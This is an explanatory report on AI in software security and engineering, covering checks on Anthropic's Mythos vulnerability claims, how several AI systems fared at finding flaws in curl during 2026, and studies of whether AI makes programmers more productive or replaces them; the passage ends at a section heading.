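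Slow repairs are weak evidence about whether the model can find flaws. The 94.2% accuracy rate that Anthropic reports is more relevant, but it covers only the 17% of findings that outside firms have checked. The findings counted as valid also include duplicates and flaws that maintainers have decided not to fix.

The number of duplicates rose from 2 in September to more than 1,600 in November. Garrity attributes the rise to other people finding the flaws first while Anthropic's reports waited. If he is right, people using other tools could find many of the flaws, at least by the autumn.

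Garrity also argues that the flaws were not very dangerous because, as far as he knows, attackers have used only 2 of the 442. But Glasswing was meant to tell maintainers about flaws before attackers found them, which gives attackers less chance to use them. A low number is likely whether the danger was exaggerated or the project worked, so it is weak evidence for either.

### Other models catch up

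In May, Cheng and colleagues predicted that models as capable as Mythos would be widely available within 6 to 12 months. OpenAI reached that point at about the early end of that range. CyScenarioBench, from the security-testing company Irregular, measures how often a model completes a whole attack scenario. Mythos Preview scored 29.2%. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 59% for GPT-6 Astra.

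On 1 December AISI published results for a much harder simulated network, Zero Energy. In earlier simulations, AISI had planted a route for the model to find. It planted none in Zero Energy, according to *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), and had security specialists review the design. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports these results:

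| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

AISI had switched off the safeguards in the public versions. The network again had no active defenders, and a set-up error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. Even so, AISI had spent five months building a network that followed good security practice, and its chief executive had expected the network to last much longer.

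These results concern OpenAI's models, so they can't show how good Mythos was in April. But they make it harder to dismiss Anthropic's warning about where the technology was heading. They also show that Anthropic's lead was short, so the argument that Mythos was uniquely dangerous held for only months.

### How the four charges fare

The charge of fabrication is wrong. AISI designed its own tests and counted every attempt, and maintainers have patched hundreds of the flaws.

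Anthropic selected examples that made its announcement more dramatic. It showcased flaws that had survived for decades, and the Firefox test ran without normal protections. But Mythos also did well on tasks that other people had chosen, and it succeeded on ExploitBench with a sandbox in place. The selection therefore did not create a false impression of the model's ability to exploit flaws.

The charge of exaggeration is partly right. Anthropic called Mythos a leap in both finding and exploiting flaws, but the evidence is strong only for exploitation. None of these tests compared Mythos with older models at finding flaws in whole programs at equal cost, so the size of that advance is still unknown. The model also overrated the severity of many flaws, but this doesn't overturn the claim to have found "thousands" of serious ones. In May Anthropic estimated that 6,202 of its open-source findings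 were of high or critical severity. If only 62% deserved that rating, as in the checked group, about 3,900 would remain.

AISI, which had nothing to gain from promoting Anthropic, found that Mythos could take over a weakly defended network. That threat is much narrower than the one in Friedman's column, in which any criminal could hack any major infrastructure. Schneier may well be right that Glasswing was excellent publicity, and Anthropic's motives remain uncertain, but the model could do most of what Anthropic said it could.

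## What different AI systems found in curl in 2026

In 2026 several AI systems searched curl's source code for security flaws, and the same small group of people judged the findings. This makes curl useful for comparing the systems, although nobody planned it as a test.

### A hard target with sceptical judges

Curl has about 176,000 lines of C, and its developers have written and rewritten the average line about four times. Automated tests run on it constantly, and AI tools had searched it well before Mythos. In October 2025, the maintainers finished checking 809 possible problems from two AI companies, ZeroPath and AISLE (Stenberg's newsletter *Daniel's week*, 17 October 2025). About 15% were real and led to fixes. By May 2026, AI tools had prompted between 200 and 300 fixes and probably a dozen or more CVEs, so the easiest flaws had already been fixed.

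The maintainers didn't build any of the tools they were judging, and they have little reason to be generous, since curl's disclosure policy is never to pay for reports and every accepted flaw means more work for the team. *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025) describes a security team of seven experienced maintainers who check each claim, dismiss most of them, and rate the real flaws low, medium, high or critical. The team used to do all of this in private. *Scrutinize our assessments* (Stenberg, 2026) explains that since 26 October 2026 they have handled low and medium flaws in public, and that anyone with a convincing argument can get a rating reassessed.

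The curl maintainers who assess these reports usually know who sent them, and they use AI products from AISLE and OpenAI in their own work, so their assessments may not be impartial.

### May and June: one flaw, then eighteen

The Mythos report that reached Stenberg on 6 May listed five "confirmed" security flaws. After several hours of checking, the curl team accepted one of them, with a rating of low. Three were false alarms about behaviour that curl's documentation already describes, and the fifth was an ordinary bug. The report also described about 20 bugs that it didn't class as security flaws, and nearly all of those were real. (A customer story by AISLE has the curl project running this scan itself in June. Stenberg's own post, *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, is dated 11 May and explains that someone else ran it.)

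Stenberg called the hype "primarily marketing" because earlier AI tools had led to more fixes in curl. He acknowledged that those tools had an advantage because they went first, when there were more bugs and easier ones to find. He also presumed that the scan had a high threshold for certainty because it produced few false alarms. If so, a lower threshold might have found more real flaws but also produced more false alarms.

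Meanwhile, other people were sending in more than one report a day, about twice the rate of 2025. The next release, on 24 June, fixed 18 flaws, a record for curl. Stenberg (2026), in *The pressure*, dates the flood of good AI-assisted reports to about March, and by late May the project already had twelve confirmed flaws waiting for the release. His post on Mythos may have added to the flood but didn't start it, although AISLE (2026), in a post about the release, credits his verdict with having "unleashed a wave of research".

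By AISLE's count, its own system found six of the 18 flaws, another AI company found three, and researchers using Anthropic's and OpenAI's models found one each. Stenberg confirms AISLE's six in *Daniel's week* (26 June 2026), including one that had been in curl for more than 25 years. The figures for Anthropic's and OpenAI's models may well be too low, because the remaining seven flaws came from other people, and Stenberg says that security researchers now use AI extensively.

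The flaw credited to OpenAI's models probably came from an engineer at the security firm Trail of Bits, who spent a week on curl in cooperation with OpenAI. *Daniel's week* (12 June 2026) reports that the week produced 22 issues, one of which the team accepted as a security flaw. The Mythos scan had nearly the same yield, with one accepted flaw out of about 25 findings.

### August: an empty list, then 29 reports

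Curl accepted no security reports in July, to give the maintainers a rest. Stenberg (2026) feared a surge of reports when the project reopened on 3 August, but only seven arrived that week, and one described a real flaw. On 24 August he wrote on Mastodon that only three CVEs were pending for the next release, that Mythos "can't find any more", and that OpenAI's Codex Security "shows an empty list". ZeroPath had found nothing either.

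AISLE then ran its system on curl. A day later Stenberg posted the score as Mythos 0, AISLE 29. Fort (2026), in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*, reports that the curl team accepted six of the 29 as CVEs within days, all rated low. AISLE says only one of the 29 was a false alarm and the rest were minor bugs. By Fort's dates, AISLE reported three of the six on 26 and 27 August, after Stenberg posted the score, so it may have filed its findings in stages. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable releases of Linux, replied to Stenberg that he was seeing the same thing in Linux: "No idea what Aisle is doing differently, but wow..."

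Fort considers this an unusually clean comparison because Stenberg had published the zero result before AISLE started. That timing rules out the possibility that AISLE chose a rival afterwards for its bad result, but the comparison was still unfair to whichever tools had gone first.

Suppose a program has 40 flaws, and two equally good tools, A and B, can each find a random half of them. A goes first and finds 20, which the maintainers fix. When they run A again, it finds nothing, because every flaw it can find is gone. B then finds about 10 of the remaining 20. The public score is 0 for A and about 10 for B, but it would have been the reverse if B had gone first.

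AISLE had also searched curl before, so the flaws its older system could find were already gone. But AISLE says it made important improvements to its product in late summer. Its August scan may therefore have been more like the first run of a new tool.

### October: the worst flaw in three years

On 7 October, Stenberg announced that the next curl release would fix 22 flaws, one of them rated high (Stenberg, 2026, *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*). By the release a week later, there were 24 (Stenberg, 2026, *curl 8.23.0*). This broke the June record, in a release cycle two weeks shorter than usual.

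AISLE found 18 of the 24 CVEs. Another five from 2025, six from June and six from August brought its total to 35. It had also reported 160 other bugs. In *A curl audit by Aisle* (2026), Stenberg confirms the 35 and says that no other group or individual has found as many CVEs in curl.

*A UAF turned RCE* (Stenberg, 2026) credits the serious flaw to Luna Tong of Anthropic, not to AISLE. Tong used Anthropic's new OSS Scanner, a service that searches open-source projects for flaws, and reported this one on 15 September, about three weeks after Stenberg had written that Mythos couldn't find any more. In the worst case, a malicious server could run its own code on the computer of someone uploading data to it. The team rated the flaw high rather than critical because an attack depends on so many conditions that Stenberg considered success unlikely. It was still curl's first high-severity flaw since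 October 2023, and the team brought the release forward because of it.

According to Programmez!'s *curl 8.23.0* (2026), the flaw affects every version from 8.12.0 to 8.22.0, so it was already in the code during the May and August scans. The May report listed the part of curl that contains the flaw among the areas covered, but reported no flaws of that general type. AISLE's August scan of the whole codebase evidently missed it too.

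Between Stenberg's post in May and the October release, curl published 51 more flaws, bringing its total from 188 to 239. The May scan had found one of them. Some of the others may have entered the code after the scan, but most were probably already there, since curl's flaws have typically gone unnoticed for years. In June, their median age was over six years.

When an AI system reports no more flaws, that result applies to one model in one set-up, so it is weak evidence about how many flaws remain in the code.

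### November: 45 reports, five accepted

At the end of October, a curl maintainer signed the project up for OSS Scanner. On 5 November the service sent the team one email listing 45 claimed security flaws and 23 ordinary bugs. According to Stenberg (2026) in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, the team accepted five of the 45 as security flaws, including the only one that Anthropic's system had rated medium, which they downgraded to low. They judged 36 to be ordinary bugs and three not to be bugs. The remaining report was completely wrong, and its suggested patch would have introduced the reported flaw.

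Of the 45 reports, 41 described real problems, but only five described security flaws. Stenberg concluded that the reports were of high quality but "way too eager" to call things vulnerabilities. Ordinary bugs made up 80% of these reports, compared with an average of about 43% of reports to curl earlier in the year. The model also overrated the severity of many flaws in Glasswing's wider results. A slide from Stenberg's October talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), similarly describes AI as great at finding bugs but "still weak at understanding security context".

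The low number also reflects a change in how the team judges reports. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) complains that AI models keep finding strange combinations of options that misbehave but that nobody is likely to use. The project can't ignore minor flaws, because someone else in the CVE system would register them, but he says he will turn down more reports that don't affect any real user. By November the team had tightened its criteria for a low-severity rating, so some of the 36 ordinary bugs might have become CVEs if they had been reported in the spring.

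| Search | Reported | Accepted as security flaws | Ordinary bugs | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos, run by a third party, May | 5, plus about 20 labelled as bugs | 1 | 1 of the 5 | 3 |
| Trail of Bits engineer, June | 22 | 1 | Most of the rest, with some unclear documentation | A few |
| AISLE, August | 29 | 6 | 22 | 1 |
| OSS Scanner, November | 45, plus 23 labelled as bugs | 5 | 36 of the 45 | 4 |

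The curl team accepted 21% of AISLE's reports and 11% of OSS Scanner's, but the rates aren't directly comparable because the team judged AISLE's reports before it tightened its criteria. OSS Scanner also searched a later version of the code, which no longer contained the bugs AISLE had found.

### Does AISLE's system beat the models?

AISLE treats its curl results as support for what it calls "system over model". In this view, finding flaws has many stages, such as choosing where to look, checking each suspicion and discarding false alarms. A harness that uses several agents and organizes these stages well can beat a leading AI company's product, even with smaller, cheaper models. AISLE says security is primarily an engineering problem, not a matter of computing power.

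There is strong evidence that AISLE's search of curl was the most productive. People outside the company accepted its findings in three successive releases, and its 35 CVEs are on record. The reason for its success is much harder to establish.

Fort's post doesn't name the models used in the August scan, so nobody outside AISLE knows what they were. If a leading model did the hardest parts, the result is partly due to that model. The post doesn't give the cost of the scan either, so AISLE may have got its result by searching for longer than the others.

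People also did some of the work. Stenberg writes that several AISLE engineers spent a lot of time and energy on curl over the year, and he praises the "team of skilled humans" behind the findings. By contrast, the May scan was a single job by someone Stenberg doesn't name. Fort describes AISLE's system as autonomous, but people could improve its score considerably by choosing which code it examines or removing weak reports before anyone at curl sees them.

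A CVE count also credits only whoever reports a flaw first. Stenberg lists duplicates as a problem in his slides, since several people often run the same tools. And the count weights every flaw equally. In the October release, AISLE was credited with reporting 18 flaws and Anthropic with the worst one, and it isn't obvious which record a curl user should value more.

Anthropic's own results show how difficult it is to identify why AI systems find more flaws. In August Mythos found nothing more in curl. In September someone at Anthropic found the worst flaw in three years, and in November the company's OSS Scanner found dozens of real problems. If the scanner uses the same model as the August scan, only the harness, the budget or the operator can have improved, which makes this a good example of AISLE's thesis. If it uses a newer model, the improvement may be due to that model. Anthropic released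 Fable 5.1 on 1 September, but Stenberg doesn't think the company officially says which model the scanner uses.

AISLE also has a commercial interest in its explanation, because it sells a harness and benefits if customers conclude that its harness beats another company's model. Fort's post ends with a sales pitch for a scan of the reader's code, and in November AISLE announced that the AI company Cohere had acquired it. This interest is no reason to doubt the 35 CVEs, which curl's maintainers accepted.

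Stenberg's verdict in May holds up fairly well as a description of the scan he received, and nothing since has shown that Mythos was far ahead of other tools at finding flaws in curl. But the September report showed that a single scan was a poor guide to what Anthropic's systems could find there. Stenberg had warned in May that there was more to find.

### A comparison that would settle it

Settling the question would require testing every combination of several models and harnesses on curl. For example, an evaluator could test a leading Anthropic model, a leading OpenAI model and a cheap open model, each in AISLE's system, OSS Scanner and a minimal harness. Testing each of the nine combinations three times would take 27 runs.

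All 27 runs would have to search the same commit, a snapshot of the code at one moment, so that no system benefits or suffers from earlier fixes. A recent commit is safer than the version Mythos scanned in May. People have since found dozens of flaws that were probably in the May version, and the evaluator could count how many each system catches, but curl has published the details and a newer model may have learned them in training. With a recent commit, the evaluator could pool every confirmed finding from the runs and measure what share of the pool each combination found.

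Each run would get the same budget in dollars and the same number of human hours, preferably none. The same people would judge every report, using a written threshold they set in advance. They shouldn't know which system produced a report, so someone would first have to put the reports into a common format and merge duplicates.

AISLE's thesis would be right, at least for curl, if its harness found more than the other two with every model. The thesis would be wrong if the strongest model found more in every harness and changing the harness made little difference. A mixed result is also quite possible, with a good harness helping the cheap model a lot and the leading models only a little.

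Curl alone might not be enough to show which AI system is better at finding flaws. If two equally good systems found 18 flaws between them, with no overlap, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 6 would happen by chance about a quarter of the time. Also testing the systems on other heavily audited programs, such as OpenSSL and the Linux kernel, would make the comparison more reliable.

The companies would also have to cooperate. AISLE describes its system as model-independent, so it should be able to swap models easily, but Anthropic would have to let its scanner run OpenAI's models. Judging the reports would probably be the hardest part. If every run produced 29 reports, as AISLE's did in August, there would be 783 to assess before merging duplicates. Stenberg says assessing a report takes hours to days. At two hours each, the work would take one person about nine months, and curl's maintainers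 are already overloaded. The sponsor would need to pay for qualified judges as well as computing.

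## Whether AI makes software engineers more productive

In June 2026 Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Outside studies have found much smaller gains, and one well-known trial found that AI slowed programmers down. The results differ in large part because the studies measure different things.

| What a study measures | How it can mislead |
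|---|---|
| Time per task | People may keep the tasks that suit AI best out of the study |
| Code written | AI may take more lines to do the same job |
| Changes merged | Developers can split one change into several, and reviewers can become less strict |
| Software released | A release may contain one small fix or a year's work |
| Software used | Good software can take a long time to find its users |

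### "AI writes most of our code"

Anthropic also reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase as of May, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's leaders put the figure above 90% when scripts and experimental code are included.

Either way, the share doesn't show whether the total amount of code has grown. Suppose an engineer used to write 100 lines a day. If AI now writes 80 of those 100 lines, its share is 80% and output hasn't changed. If the engineer still writes 100 lines and AI adds 400, its share is also 80%, but output is five times as large. The share also doesn't show whether the code is useful.

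Programmers who use AI more don't always become more productive. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* describes a study of 30 million code contributions. The study found that programmers in the United States were using AI for about a third of their new functions by the end of 2024. Less experienced programmers used it most, but the productivity gains went to experienced ones.

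The eightfold figure is more informative than the share because it describes a total. But it still counts lines of code, and Anthropic calls it "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain.

### METR's 2025 trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial run for METR with 16 developers of large open-source projects. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

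Each developer listed real tasks, such as bug fixes and new features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A random draw with even odds then decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. Because the developers defined the tasks first, AI couldn't inflate the result by producing more code or pull requests. Random assignment also stopped them from saving AI for the easy tasks. They mostly used Cursor, a code editor, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

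Over 246 tasks, the developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts had also predicted savings, with economists estimating 39% and machine-learning researchers 38%.

The developers also reported their own working hours, but those are much easier to report than the time AI saved. To estimate time saved, people have to imagine doing the same task without AI, and they can't check their guess by repeating the task because they would remember the first attempt. AI may also make work feel quicker by making it less tiring, and some of the developers said that using AI took less effort.

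Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible reasons for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers knew their code so well that AI had little to add, and the tools were unreliable and struggled with such large projects. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output.

Earlier experiments had found that AI made people 21% to 56% faster, but on isolated tasks. The 56% came from a test in which programmers wrote a very basic web server, a small job that resembles a lot of the code in a model's training data. Becker and colleagues also warned against generalising from their own result, and thought that AI might speed people up considerably on small, new projects.

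The trial is now out of date as a measure of AI. Anthropic notes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could complete tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, and that a year later Opus 4.6 could complete tasks that take a person 12 hours. The gap between the developers' impressions and their measured times is still relevant, because many newer claims rely on asking people how much AI helps them.

### Developers who wouldn't work without AI

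METR (2026) began a larger experiment in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. They worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 projects. For the returning developers, AI cut the time per task by an estimated 18%, with a confidence interval from 38% less time to 9% more. For the new developers, the estimate was 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero change.

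Bowley (2026) complains in *METR's developer productivity research* that people on social media reported METR's numbers as an 18% productivity boost. METR had published the numbers to explain why it didn't trust them. More developers were refusing to do half their work without AI, even at $50 an hour for tasks they chose themselves. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided any task that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it.

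The problems don't all push the estimate in the same direction.

| Problem | Likely effect on the estimated time saving |
|---|---|
| The most enthusiastic AI users stayed out | Too small |
| METR paid $50 an hour instead of $150, so more people declined | Too small |
| Participants held back tasks on which they expected AI to help most | Too small |
| Some participants didn't finish tasks they had to do without AI | Too small, if they gave up on the longest ones |
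| Participants worked on other things while their agents ran | Too small if they counted the waiting time, too large if they forgot time spent supervising |
| The finished work differed in quality with and without AI | Either way |
| Participants chose different kinds of task because they had agents | The time saved may overstate the value gained |

METR considers the first and third problems the most serious, so it thinks the true time saving was probably larger than its estimates. It believes AI was speeding developers up by early 2026, but says its data are only very weak evidence of how much.

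*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an outside reanalysis, offers some support. It estimates a 6% speedup overall and 12% on tasks where developers had predicted a large benefit, which are the tasks people were most inclined to withhold. But the developer who gained most had an estimated speedup of only 25%.

The refusals are only weak evidence that AI had become more useful, because many of the developers in the first trial kept using Cursor afterwards even though AI had slowed them down.

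### A company that ordered its engineers to double their output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged within twelve months. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at the company from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

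An order like this can lead people to inflate the count, most easily by splitting one change into several. He and colleagues found little sign of that. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and the number of new features and bug fixes grew faster than the total. Developers worked slightly more days, but this explains at most a fifth of the gain.

It is harder to say how much of the doubling AI caused, because developers chose when to start using it. He and colleagues measured how each developer's output changed after starting to use AI, and compared this with the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. Their preferred estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. About 12% came as soon as a developer started, and the rest built up with use. Two other methods, designed for cases where people start at different times, gave average gains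 of only about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the usual 5% level. He and colleagues think these methods wrongly count some of AI's effect as change that would have happened over time anyway, but they accept that the size of the effect is uncertain.

In code repositories created before 2022, the gain was about 12% and could have been due to chance. In newer ones, it was 44%. This is consistent with METR's first trial, in which AI did badly on old, large projects.

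The share of pull requests that the company later reverted, or undid, didn't rise. This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but code that works today can still be hard to maintain next year, and the revert rate wouldn't show that.

By the end, AI wrote about 90% of the company's pull requests. The company could therefore have said "AI writes 90% of our code" and been roughly right, but its engineers were making about twice as many changes as before, not ten times as many.

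Conditions were also close to ideal because the company did not limit spending on AI tools. Its monthly bill for Claude Code rose twentyfold, from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7 times. He and colleagues regard their estimates as an upper bound for the industry.

### From code written to software used

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed the effects further in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, using records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where most open-source projects keep their code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people were quietly using AI. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone.

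| Measure | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

A company could use the same data to announce 17 times as much code or 30% more releases. The increase is also much larger for code than for releases when only agents that work alongside a developer are counted, with 741% more lines of code, 65% more pull requests and 20% more releases.

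Demirer and colleagues then looked at four large marketplaces for apps and other software, including Apple's and Google's. More new apps had been appearing since mid-2025, especially on Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store. But the total use of new apps in their first three months hadn't risen in any of the four, and a larger share of them failed to attract even a modest number of users. MIT Sloan, the business school where Demirer works, similarly reports no matching rise in downloads or reviews.

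This doesn't prove that the extra software is bad. People may need time to discover it, and they have limited hours to spend on apps. The data also leave out software that companies write for their own use, and a count of releases can't show whether releases contain more than they used to.

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) fills part of that gap with records of engineering work at 718 firms up to March 2026. After a firm adopted AI agents, its engineers wrote 30% more lines of code and opened 23% more pull requests. The number of issues they resolved, meaning pieces of work finished and put into use, did not rise significantly, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%. Chen and Stratton found no evidence that the issues had become bigger, which would have hidden a real gain.

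Their coding figures are lower than Demirer and colleagues' partly because they are averages over everyone at a firm, including engineers who rarely used the tools. But both studies found that most of the extra code doesn't turn into extra finished software.

### Amdahl's law

Computer designers use Amdahl's law to work out how much a faster component speeds up a whole machine. It also explains much of the gap between code and finished software. If coding takes up a share *p* of the work and AI makes it *s* times as fast, output is multiplied by:

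1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose coding takes 30 of every 100 hours of an engineer's work. Doubling its speed cuts the total to 85 hours, so output rises by about 18%. Making it instant cuts the total to 70 hours and raises output by about 43%, which is the most any model can achieve by speeding up coding alone. To double the engineer's output, AI would have to make coding instant and also cut the other 70 hours to 50.

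The GitHub results fit this reasonably well. If we treat 2.8 times as many commits as coding 2.8 times as fast, the law predicts 30% more output when coding makes up about 36% of the work.

Amdahl's law assumes people keep doing the same mix of work, and they don't. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, points out that if coding was half of an engineer's job and the rest was a strict bottleneck, even instant coding could only double the amount of code. At Anthropic, the amount of code went up eightfold. Some of that may be padding, but engineers also write code they would never have bothered to write by hand. They can sometimes use code in place of other work too, such as by building two versions of a feature instead of debating which is better.

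Demirer and colleagues allow for such substitution in their model. They estimate its elasticity, which measures how easily AI's output can replace human effort at the next stage, at 0.25. Zero would mean no substitution is possible, and 0.25 is low enough that the human stages still hold back most of the gain.

### Can agents review the code as well?

Review is the human stage that comes under the most pressure. Suppose the engineer's 100 hours consist of 30 for coding, 20 for reviewing other people's changes and 50 for everything else. If AI makes coding instant and reviewing time stays the same, the total is 70 hours and the productivity gain is 43%. If the extra code makes reviewing take 50% longer, the total is 80 hours and the gain is 25%. If agents halve the reviewing time instead, the total is 60 hours and the gain is 67%.

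At the company with the doubling order, the number of pull requests more than tripled while the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice the load. Pull requests written by AI took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than comparable ones by the same author. Chen and Stratton also found longer reviews, with more comments and revision requests.

The company coped by handing much of the review work to AI. Between the start and end of the study, the share of pull requests with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%.

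So agents can relieve the bottleneck, at least in the sense that the company kept merging changes without reverting more of them. It's less clear whether they review as well as people do. Anthropic found in a retrospective analysis that an AI review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website. All of those bugs had got past Anthropic's engineers, so AI review is a useful addition. But the analysis doesn't cover the bugs that people caught, so a company that wants to replace human reviewers can't use it to estimate how many of those an AI would miss.

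Maintainers in METR's merge study would have rejected about half of the AI patches that had passed automated tests, which is some reason for caution. Those patches came from older models, and Anthropic says many of its staff now consider Claude's code about as good as their own. But Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't keep up with what Claude writes.

### Are engineers really several times more productive?

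Companies' boldest productivity claims come from staff surveys. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 employees in its research teams, and the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower.

Survey answers about productivity depend on whether people are thinking of speed or value. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April and asked about the two separately. The median answer was that AI made them three times as fast but made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the wording of the question. For example, an engineer might spend an hour using AI to build a chart that would have taken 16 hours by hand but is worth about an hour's work. The engineer built the chart 16 times as fast but gained no value over an hour of ordinary work. Epoch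 AI estimated how long engineers would have needed to do their Codex work without AI. It warns that these estimates are an upper bound on the time saved, because the engineers would have built less without AI.

METR's own staff, who know about the 2025 trial, reported smaller gains in value than any other group in the survey. METR also looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could inspect public work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR (2026) had already judged, in a review of Anthropic's February risk report, that the staff survey the report cited provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small.

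Kwa tried to work out what eight times as much code might mean for a researcher's total output. If coding took half of the researcher's time before AI, a standard economic formula says output grows by the square root of 8, or about 2.8 times. The amount of code may also be misleading, because developers in METR's first trial wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code has become 1.8 times as wordy, the gain is roughly twofold. Kwa's best guess is a gain of about 2.5 times, counting only AI's help with coding, though others at METR disagree. All this assumes that researchers divide their time sensibly, and Kwa admits that they may write more code simply because it has become fun.

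The best support for Anthropic comes from a METR study, conducted between August and October, of how fast the company's models were improving. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the models were improving at about twice the earlier pace on well-defined tasks, and that METR tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the acceleration. The estimated speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted much of the most informative evidence. But Anthropic's engineers are trying to produce better models, so the rate of improvement is a much closer measure of their output than lines of code.

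The evidence supports companies' claims that AI substantially increases the number of changes their engineers make, and a doubling is believable under good conditions. It counts against claims that four or eight times as much code means four or eight times as much useful software, because the gains in finished software were much smaller. Developers on GitHub published about 30% more releases, but researchers found no significant rise in the issues resolved at 718 firms and no rise in the total use of new apps. The 19% slowdown that some sceptics still cite was measured with early-2025 tools, so it is out of date, as are the studies of autocomplete.

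Even the newer field studies end in spring 2026, before Anthropic released Fable 5. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published on 30 November, gives some idea of what has changed since. It randomly assigned people to use either Fable 5 or Opus 4.6 while they tried to make an AI training program run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what the others achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. The pilot had no group working without AI, and AI is best suited to tasks like this one, with a single number to improve. But if the gain from the newer model is anywhere near as large in ordinary engineering, the field studies understate how much AI can now help programmers.

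## Whether AI is replacing software engineers

When AI makes engineers more productive, a company can build more software with the same staff or the same software with fewer people. Predictions that AI will replace software engineers assume that companies will mostly cut staff. But people use the word "replace" for four quite different claims:

- AI does some of the tasks that engineers used to do.
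- AI does an engineer's whole job unaided.
- AI lets a firm employ fewer engineers than it otherwise would.
- AI shrinks the occupation, so that fewer people work as software engineers.

AI has taken over some software engineering tasks, including writing most of the code at Anthropic and some other companies, but there is no good evidence that it can do the whole job. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, presents an index of how much of the company's AI research and development Claude does, on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Claude "led" about 26% of the work in August, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude does most of a task from a high-level instruction and people only supervise. None of the work was fully autonomous.

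Anthropic built the index from about 15,000 tasks in its internal records, and a separate copy of Claude rated the level of automation. Outsiders can't check the 26% figure. The zero figure is easier to believe, because a company that sells Claude has little reason to understate Claude's abilities. It also fits Epoch AI's test, in which none of six leading models met the institute's standard for an employee.

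Payroll and hiring records show whether the firms they cover employ fewer engineers, while national surveys show whether the whole occupation is shrinking. Employment at those firms and national employment can move in opposite directions, because an engineer whom a technology company doesn't hire may find work at a bank or a hospital. Either can also fall for reasons unrelated to AI.

### Executives' predictions

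In May 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI could eliminate roughly half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. It is too early to call the prediction wrong, but companies have been planning much smaller cuts. The Richmond Fed's *How Might AI Change the Workplace?* (2026) describes a survey of financial executives, with 748 responses collected between November 2025 and January 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that about 44% of firms planned some AI-related job cuts in 2026, but the researchers calculated that these would amount to only 0.4% of all jobs, or about 502,000, of which only about half were white-collar.

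In the summer of 2025, 32% of respondents to a McKinsey survey expected AI to reduce headcount at their organizations over the next year. McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts* reports that only 14% of respondents in 2026 said it had, though 39% expected a reduction in the coming year.

Some predictions are too vague to check. According to Growth Acceleration Partners' *Human + AI in Software Development*, Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, called coding "practically solved" and predicted that the title of software engineer would soon disappear, perhaps replaced by "builder" or "product manager". "Soon" has no deadline, and the title could disappear without anyone losing their job if employers only renamed the role. Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) reported in October that US software job listings had risen 15%, led by senior and AI-related roles.

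### The argument that engineers will stay

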